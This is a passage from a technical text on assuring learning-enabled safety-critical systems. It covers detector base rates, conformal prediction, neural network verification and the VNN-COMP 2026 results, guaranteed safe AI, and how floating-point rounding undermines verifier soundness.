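Even a detector far better than these would produce mostly false alarms if danger were rare enough. Suppose one frame in a million is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of dangerous frames and 1% of harmless ones. In 100 million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 999,999) ≈ 1 in 10,000

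At ten frames a second, the car would raise an alarm every ten seconds and encounter a dangerous frame about once every 28 hours. If it made an emergency stop at every alarm, it would be unusable.

The detector still provides some information. An alarm raises the chance of danger a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, which might justify a mild response such as slowing slightly. A frame without an alarm has about a one in 100 million chance of being dangerous.

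For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in a million. Waiting for three alarms in a row would achieve this if frames were independent, since 0.01³ is one in a million. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm on one tends to repeat on the next.

The same detector would be much more useful where unfamiliar inputs are common. If 5% of a hospital's scans came from an unfamiliar type of scanner, 84% of the detector's alarms would be real, and each false alarm would take a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

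### Confidence and conformal prediction

Instead of raising an alarm, a network could give a reliable estimate of its own chance of error. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Many networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out examples. For logits of 10 and 5, setting T to 2 lowers the top probability from 99.3% to 92.4% without changing the predicted label.

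Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out examples. The match holds on average for similar data but can fail on other data. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, scaling did not make confidence better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 52.8% with scaling and 53.2% without it.

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee even if the network's confidence is badly calibrated. An engineer chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and then follows four steps.

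1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q. It is roughly the 90th percentile.
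4. For a new input, list every label whose score would be q or less. This list is the prediction set.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 10%, k is 900. If the 900th score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives pedestrian a probability of 0.6, cyclist 0.3 and post 0.1, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist. For a clearer image, the set might contain only pedestrian. The method also works for numerical predictions. If the score is the error in an estimated distance and q is 1.2 metres, the prediction becomes a range extending 1.2 metres either side of the estimate.

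The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is different from a monitor's coverage of dangerous situations. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets are larger.

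A bound on average error can be useful in an assurance case. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that, if every wrong answer counts as a failure, a classifier's average error, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in the safety standard IEC 61508.

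However, average coverage can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 10% of driving is at night, and the prediction sets contain the true label 95% of the time by day but only 45% of the time at night. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee still holds. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, but they then need enough examples of each. They also need to know which conditions to separate, and a weakness might appear only in a combination they hadn't considered, such as wet roads at dusk.

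### Why an error rate of one in a million needs a million examples

Step 3 works only if position k exists in the list, so k can be no larger than n. This requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For α = 10⁻⁶, the calibration set must have at least 999,999 examples. With fewer, the method can keep its guarantee only by putting every label in every set, which gives the car no useful information.

With exactly 999,999 examples, q is the highest score in the calibration set, so one labelling mistake can make the prediction sets useless. If somebody labelled a clear picture of a pedestrian as a post, the network would give "post" almost no probability. q would then be close to 1, and nearly every set would contain nearly every label.

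The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. For a particular set of a million examples, there is about a 37% chance that the true error rate is above one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3 million examples, the same 3/L as in failure-free testing. Conformal prediction therefore does not reduce the amount of evidence that very low failure rates require. The examples must also be exchangeable with those in service, and a million frames from a hundred drives count as far fewer than a million separate examples.

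### When the data change

Exchangeability fails when conditions in service differ from those in the calibration set. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − d, where d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. If 0.1% of driving takes place in snow and the calibration set has no snow, d is at least 0.001. A guaranteed error rate of at most one in a million then weakens to, at best, about one in a thousand.

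Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs by counting some calibration examples more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, but half of the driving in service is at night. Each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of about 0.56. The calculation then reflects the new mix, although the weighted set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted images. The method assumes that engineers know the weights or can estimate them well. It also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so any given image still has the same chance of showing a pedestrian. Finally, the calibration data must include every kind of condition found in service, because weighting cannot correct for snow if no calibration image shows it.

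Adaptive conformal inference needs no such knowledge, because it adjusts the error setting after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the setting and makes the next sets larger, while a success lets them shrink slightly. Adding up the steps shows that the miss rate over T predictions is

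α + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

The setting cannot drift far, because the sets include everything when it is zero and nothing when it is one. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, no matter how the data change.

This method needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. That is realistic when forecasting where another car will be in one second, but much less so when identifying an object that the vehicle making the prediction passes only once. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the misses could all occur during one snowstorm.

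Adaptation is also impractical when the target error rate is very low. With a target of one in a million and a step size of 0.01, a single miss makes the method include every label for about the next million predictions. At ten predictions a second, the output is useless for about 28 hours. The miss that triggered this may also have already caused an accident.

### Combining confidence from several monitors

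A system may have several monitors, each with its own confidence that some condition holds. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a way to combine these confidences. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers had proved that a model of the vehicle was safe under assumptions such as limited sonar errors and predictable steering. During the mission, the monitors estimate how likely each assumption is to be true.

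A logical formula determines which assumptions matter at a given moment. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, its estimate of the distance must be accurate. The distance is irrelevant if the vehicle has detected nothing, but then it must not have missed an obstacle. The combined confidence is meant to be a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe, since a false assumption does not always lead to an accident. The bound holds only if every monitor's confidence is calibrated and the list of assumptions that could fail is complete.

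It also requires knowing how the monitors' errors are related. Suppose safety depends on three assumptions, each of which holds with 99% confidence. The confidence that all three hold is 97.03% if they are independent and 97% under the worst possible dependence, so assuming independence hardly matters. It matters far more when one monitor is supposed to catch what another misses, as with the camera and lidar detectors that missed the same objects.

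Ruchkin and colleagues reject simple multiplication because the assumptions are not independent. For example, murky water can blur the sonar image and make the obstacle detector miss objects, report ones that aren't there and misjudge distances, all at the same time. They suggest learning the dependence from training data and simulations, or perhaps estimating it during operation. Their paper proposes a plan and reports no test results. The dependence matters most in rare conditions, where training data are scarcest.

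## What a mathematical proof about a neural network covers

Conformal prediction limits how often a network is wrong on average. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including untested inputs. If it succeeds, the set contains no rare exceptions, so nobody needs billions of test hours to look for them. The value of the proof depends on which inputs the set contains and which property the engineers chose.

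### Proving a property for every input

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs X and a property that the output should have. The verifier tries either to prove that the property holds for every x in X or to find a counterexample, an input in X for which it fails. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that f(x) is never negative. It never is. As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. But nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers calculate bounds instead. The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

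1. x is between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) is too.
2. x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The bounds [−1, 2] are correct but too loose to prove that f(x) ≥ 0. The method does not account for both neurons receiving the same x, so its lower bound is −1, which would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second.

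The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the input range at x = 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the difference is between 0 and 1. When x is between 1 and 2, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the difference is again at least 0. These two cases cover every input. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, splits any case it cannot prove or disprove, and repeats until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

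Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between x = 0 and x = 2, ReLU(x − 1) never rises above the straight line x/2. Since ReLU(x) equals x in this range,

f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

which proves the property without any split. For the upper bound, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. This gives f(x) ≤ 2 − α, and the best choice, α = 1, gives the true maximum of 1. In a large network, each neuron of this kind has its own α. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts them together by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

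### Why some networks remain hard

Only the second neuron needed splitting, because its input x − 1 could be negative or positive. Each such neuron may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these cases, but nobody knows a method that does so efficiently for every network.

The reason comes from complexity theory. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with up to three terms, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A ReLU network can encode any such problem. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause gets a neuron. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out in-between values such as 0.5, the network also computes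 ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes all the clause neurons and all these differences zero.

A verifier that could always tell whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem. Guy Katz and colleagues used constructions of this kind in 2017 to prove that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that always found a counterexample in polynomial time, or established that none exists, could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question.

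NP-complete problems need not take fully exponential time. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a computer-checked proof, released by OpenAI in October 2026, that 3-SAT can be solved in less than fully exponential time, which disproves a widely held hypothesis. Many practical cases are far easier than the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

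### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives every verifier the same networks, properties and time limits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, a new entrant, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck finished well ahead of NeuralSAT, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, lists as the 2025 runner-up.

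One of the oldest tests is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. A typical property to verify is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. The leading tools now solve many of these problems in about five seconds or less.

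The results below are α,β-CROWN's on some of the other tests.

| Network and task | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Power grid control | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
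| Small-image classifiers chosen partly for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The first row shows that proving a property of a large network can be feasible if the set of inputs is small enough. These percentages are not success rates for real products, because the people who propose the tests choose the properties and sometimes remove problems that are too easy or have obvious counterexamples.

YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors. This test uses a YOLO network with most of it replaced by a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The property requires at least one of the network's boxes to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence when the pixel values change slightly.

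In the moving-camera test, the camera shifts by as little as 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turns by as little as 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h travels 10⁻⁵ metres in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covered 10⁻⁵ metres either way, a single metre of movement would need 50,000 proofs. Covering every combination of position within that metre and angle within ten degrees would need about a billion proofs for one unchanging scene.

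The six counterexamples in this test may also be images that no camera would take. The verifier receives a range of values for each pixel, calculated from the camera's movement, and allows any combination of values within those ranges, although real movement changes the pixels together. A set that is easy to describe mathematically can therefore include impossible images and still leave out many that a camera could take.

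Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition was trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. It classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66.0%, which is the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour of each pixel can alter the answer. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6% of the images. For most of the other images in the gap between the two figures, it found a change that altered the network's answer.

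For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design reached 57.2% standard accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a developer who wants these proofs must currently accept many more mistakes on ordinary images.

### Stability is not correct perception

Most of the image properties in the competition concern stability, meaning that the network's answer does not change when the image changes slightly. A network that labels every image "empty road" would pass every stability test, but a car relying on it would not brake for pedestrians.

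Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's label matches the one a person gave and a verifier proves that nearby images get the same label. These proofs cover only small regions around the test images, and a new frame from a car's camera will almost certainly fall outside all of them. The car could run the verifier on each new frame, if the verifier were fast enough, but it could prove at most that nearby images get the same label. It could not prove that the label is right, because nobody has labelled the new frame.

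The changes that matter on a road also differ from the ones verifiers usually consider. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts limits on pixel changes with rain, fog and alterations that people make to a scene. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left can change the pixels along a sharp edge by 100 levels or more, though a person would barely notice.

Engineers want to prove that the network detects a pedestrian whenever one is in view. To state this as a verification problem, they would need a formula that determines from the pixels whether an image shows a pedestrian. The formula would have to include a person half hidden by a van but exclude a person pictured on a poster. Nobody can write such a formula, so the property that a verifier can prove differs from the one that safety requires. This difference is called the specification gap.

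The gap is much narrower where the inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of angles and speeds. In the power grid test, a network proposes generator settings, and the properties to be proved limit how far those settings may violate the requirements for power balance, voltage and the load on each line. Engineers had equations for these requirements long before they had neural networks. A proof can therefore give them useful information about a physical system when the system's relevant behaviour has already been reduced to numbers and equations.

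Some researchers try to make proofs about image-processing networks feasible by training a second network to generate the images. One test in the competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. An image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the steering network. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as one network, so it can prove a statement about every position in a range instead of every change to some pixels. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems of this kind.

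This is progress, because the property now concerns the aircraft. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and two numbers have to represent every shadow, puddle and worn marking on the taxiway. If the generator never learned to produce low sun on wet tarmac, the proof does not cover that condition. Showing that the generator can produce everything that matters is again a problem without a specification.

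### From a network property to a safe vehicle

Suppose engineers could close the gap for one function, and a verifier proved that a network estimates the distance to any obstacle to within 1 metre for every image in a set X. The car in the earlier braking example needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it takes ten images a second, it travels about 1.4 metres between them. It should therefore brake whenever the estimated distance is 21 + 1 + 1.4 = 23.4 metres or less. It will then never hit a stationary obstacle, provided that:

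- every image the camera takes in service belongs to X, even when the lens is dirty;
- the rest of the software passes on each estimate within the assumed delay;
- the tyres and the road allow the assumed braking;
- the obstacle really is stationary.

The verifier proves none of these conditions, so engineers need separate evidence for each. If they retrain the network, they also need a new proof about it. A wider set X makes the first condition easier to justify but the proof harder to find. Bensalem and colleagues describe the general problem as extending guarantees from single inputs to the whole model, and then to the whole system. They conclude that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems, and propose statistical guarantees instead.

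A proof can cover movement over time if engineers have a model of how the vehicle moves. They look for an invariant set, which is a set of safe states such that a vehicle in the set at the start of a time step is still in it at the end. A vehicle that starts in the set then stays safe for as long as the model is right, because each step ends in a state where the next can begin. A verifier therefore has to check only one time step for every state in the set.

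The competition includes problems of this type with two to six state variables. In a related test, a network controls a small quadrotor drone, and the verifier checks that the drone will settle into a stable position. α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and disproving 12. The drone in these problems is simulated by another small neural network, which the proposers trained to imitate the equations of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. A proof of stability for this model applies to a real drone only to the extent that the drone behaves like the model.

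### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for connecting proofs with the world is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model must include every future effect that matters for safety, and should overestimate the dangers where it cannot be exact.

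They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence in highly capable systems, partly because people may deliberately look for inputs that the testers missed. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while later bridges, designed with better theory, fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the claim that theory can make engineering far safer. But bridge designers gained a theory of loads and materials, and nobody has a comparable theory of what pedestrians look like or what they will do next.

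Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposals speculative. They think avoiding faults in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of its inner workings and its surroundings, which is currently infeasible for AI. The need to understand the inner workings is the weaker part of this objection, since a verifier can sometimes prove a property of a network that no person understands. The objection about surroundings applies directly to the world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the starting conditions.

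A simple calculation shows how much accuracy the plan may need. Suppose a verifier proves that in the world model, an accident happens with probability at most δ in any hour. If the model's probability for any event may be wrong by as much as η, the real probability of an accident can be as high as

δ + η

With δ = 10⁻⁹ and η = 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed limit is only about one in 10,000. A limit near 10⁻⁹ would require the model to be right about accidents to within about 10⁻⁹, and checking that by observation alone would take billions of hours. Good average predictions are therefore not enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

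Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with this by exaggerating the dangers, so that the model has to include what really happens but need not give it the right probability. A model might let pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, which covers nearly everyone without having to predict where each person will go. But a pedestrian in that model could move more than 7 metres in the 2.5 seconds that a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, so a car that had to be safe in every case could not pass anyone on the pavement at that speed. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that systems designed for exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that they were less safe.

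Supporters hope that AI can learn better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that an agent improves as it acts and that a verifier can analyse. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how much a simplified model differed from a detailed one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot provide strong assurance for the most advanced general-purpose systems, though continued research might.

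The largest programme inspired by these ideas has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to demonstrate AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that general-purpose models were improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to fund specialised ones. It would extend its verification tools to software and hardware, and a formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for a first demonstration. In *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Ammann, now gives cybersecurity as the programme's initial focus.

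ARIA said it changed its focus because of the pace of AI and the need for quicker results. It did not cite the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but that difficulty is much smaller in the new field, where engineers can define exactly which messages a firewall must block. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls modelling human biology wildly beyond the state of the art, but it broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

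### When AI finds the proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to obtain. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed logical rules. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how many of a set of conflicting constraints any efficient algorithm can satisfy. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) described how four papers had brought researchers about halfway to a proof.

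AI agents remove one traditional obstacle to formal verification, the shortage of people who can do it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that few software engineers could use the tools and that verified software took enormous effort to produce. Agents may make formal verification practical for much more of the world's infrastructure. They can also write new verifiers, as with Vibecheck, and search for invariant sets, which are often hard to find but much easier to check.

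Two mathematical limits remain. No prover can prove a false property, and at least 36 of the 45 traffic sign properties in the competition were false. Some true properties may also have no short proof. A single input can disprove a property, but proving it may require covering a vast number of cases, and most complexity theorists expect that for some networks no much shorter proof exists.

The larger remaining obstacle is knowing what to prove. Ammann writes that as automated proof grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and check. A recent dispute shows this can be difficult even in pure mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory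 underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the formal version is about a million lines of Lean. Five physicists checked it and were satisfied that it corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post published after the release of the Lean code, objects that the theorem is not the one the official prize problem asks for. The problem's written description excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties, and the post argues that OpenAI's result falls under this exclusion. This objection concerns what the theorem states rather than the logic of its proof, so Lean cannot settle it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

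The two sides in that dispute can at least compare the theorem with an official text, but engineers have no such text for "the car recognises pedestrians". A better prover also will not measure a road's grip or identify weather conditions missing from a world model. AI-generated proofs are therefore likely to help most with parts whose requirements engineers can already write down, such as geofence logic, the rule for switching to a backup controller, or the calculation of when to brake.

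## Whether the proof holds for the software that runs

A verifier normally proves its theorem about a network that calculates with perfect precision, but the computer in a car or aircraft rounds the result of nearly every calculation, and the order in which it adds numbers may vary. The verifier is also a computer program and has bugs of its own.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most networks run in single precision, a format that stores each number in 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits. Whole numbers up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fit exactly, but 2²⁴ + 1 needs a 25th digit, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In single precision, therefore,

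2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives the right answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 needs no rounding.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics chip (GPU) divides such a sum among many small processors, and the order of addition can change with the chip, the software library or the number of images it processes at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can break a rule that engineers take for granted. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use, should never decrease as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it does decrease, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

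Rounding can also make a proof false. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that slight changes would not alter its label. Then they searched the images covered by that proof for one that the real software labelled differently. They found such images for several implementations of the same network, with a separate search for each because their rounding errors differed.

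### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as it runs, in every order of addition the hardware might use. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this gives only theoretical soundness.

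The sum above shows the difference. A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. If it evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, the addition gives a range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, so the final range is 0 to 2. That range includes every answer the computer could produce. But if the verifier does the subtraction first, nothing needs rounding, and it concludes the answer is exactly 1. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a chip that does the addition first will output 0.

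Szász and colleagues prove that bounds calculated this way hold if the equipment always uses one order and the verifier uses the same one. If the equipment may use any order, a verifier that picks its own has no such guarantee, because some orders produce outputs outside the bounds for some inputs. More advanced methods, including linear bound propagation, have the same weakness. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't fix it, and the team suspects that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

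To test existing tools, researchers built networks that recognise handwritten digits correctly on some computers and mislabel nearly all of them on others. The numerical precision or the order of addition triggers the errors, not anything in the image. One network classified 0.11% of images correctly when a GPU processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

The team tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of the verifier that won the 2026 competition. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any image. Three of the networks had a fault triggered by the order of addition. All ten configurations passed this test on the easiest of the three, four passed on the next, and none passed on the hardest. None passed on another network, whose fault was triggered by a change of precision. The hardest network's fault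 never appeared on any of the eight setups the team tried, so the order of addition that triggers it is possible but may be rare. The precision result is more worrying in practice, because running the network in single instead of double precision was enough to trigger the fault.

Somebody has to plant faults like these. A supplier could do so, which is a real concern for a company that buys a network and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. If nobody has tampered with the network, the question is how large ordinary rounding errors are.

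### Including rounding in the proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied this with a simple kind of verifier called a certifier. It calculates the margin m by which the winning label's score exceeds a rival's. It also calculates a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast that margin can change as the input changes. If the input moves by at most ε, the margin can shrink by at most Lε, so the label cannot change as long as, for every rival,

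m > Lε

Tobler and colleagues had already built and formally verified a certifier of this kind that calculates in exact fractions. The certifier makes no rounding errors, but the networks it certifies do, so its certificates can be false. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. For changes of the usual size, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates. With 16-bit numbers, which are preferred on some AI chips, false certificates appeared for changes as large as 0.009.

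Murray then altered the networks' weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images of digits, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For small photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. A verifier that models only exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from the harmless ones.

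Murray's solution is to require a larger margin:

m > Lε + E

Here E limits how far rounding can shift the margin, both at the original input and at every input within ε of it. Calculating such a limit doesn't require finding the worst order of addition. By a classical result, when a computer adds n numbers in any order, its error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The limit becomes large when big numbers nearly cancel, which is why the new certifier refused to certify anything on the altered networks. It also grows with n. In a layer with 3,072 inputs and 16-bit numbers, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n × u is 1.5, so the permitted error is larger than all the numbers put together.

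The table gives the share of test inputs that each method can certify in single precision.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% |
| Small photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% |

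Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raises the last figure to 33.0%. In double precision, allowing for rounding does not reduce how much the method certifies, but with 16-bit numbers the method certifies nothing. The networks are small and have a simple structure, and the theory assumes that the computer rounds every operation in the standard way. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier that people would run is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

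Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right 11% of the time, wrong 3% of the time, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. They have improved over the years but are still much less useful than verifiers that ignore rounding.

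### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Specialised neural network verifiers make mistakes too, and the organisers of the annual verification competition penalise them. In the 2026 event, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second must supply its counterexample for the organisers to run the network on. If the counterexample is valid, the reported proof was wrong.

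Even this check depends on rounding. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to the same property could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could not count against another tool's proof. Fixing the version makes the verdicts repeatable, though a different computer might give a different verdict in borderline cases.

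| Verifier | Final place | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The other five tools had none. These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, with false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service. Agate is an early version by a single developer, and a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools, and most of their errors (86 and 54) came from one set of problems about classifying sentences. The published totals do not separate these two tools' false proofs from their invalid counterexamples.

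The competition can also miss false proofs, because it detects one only if another tool finds a counterexample. In a test on 200 problems with vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. The test's designers had removed problems for which a standard search found a counterexample, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that answered "proved" every time might well have received full marks, so ACT's score is not evidence that it has a better method for these networks, although it may have one.

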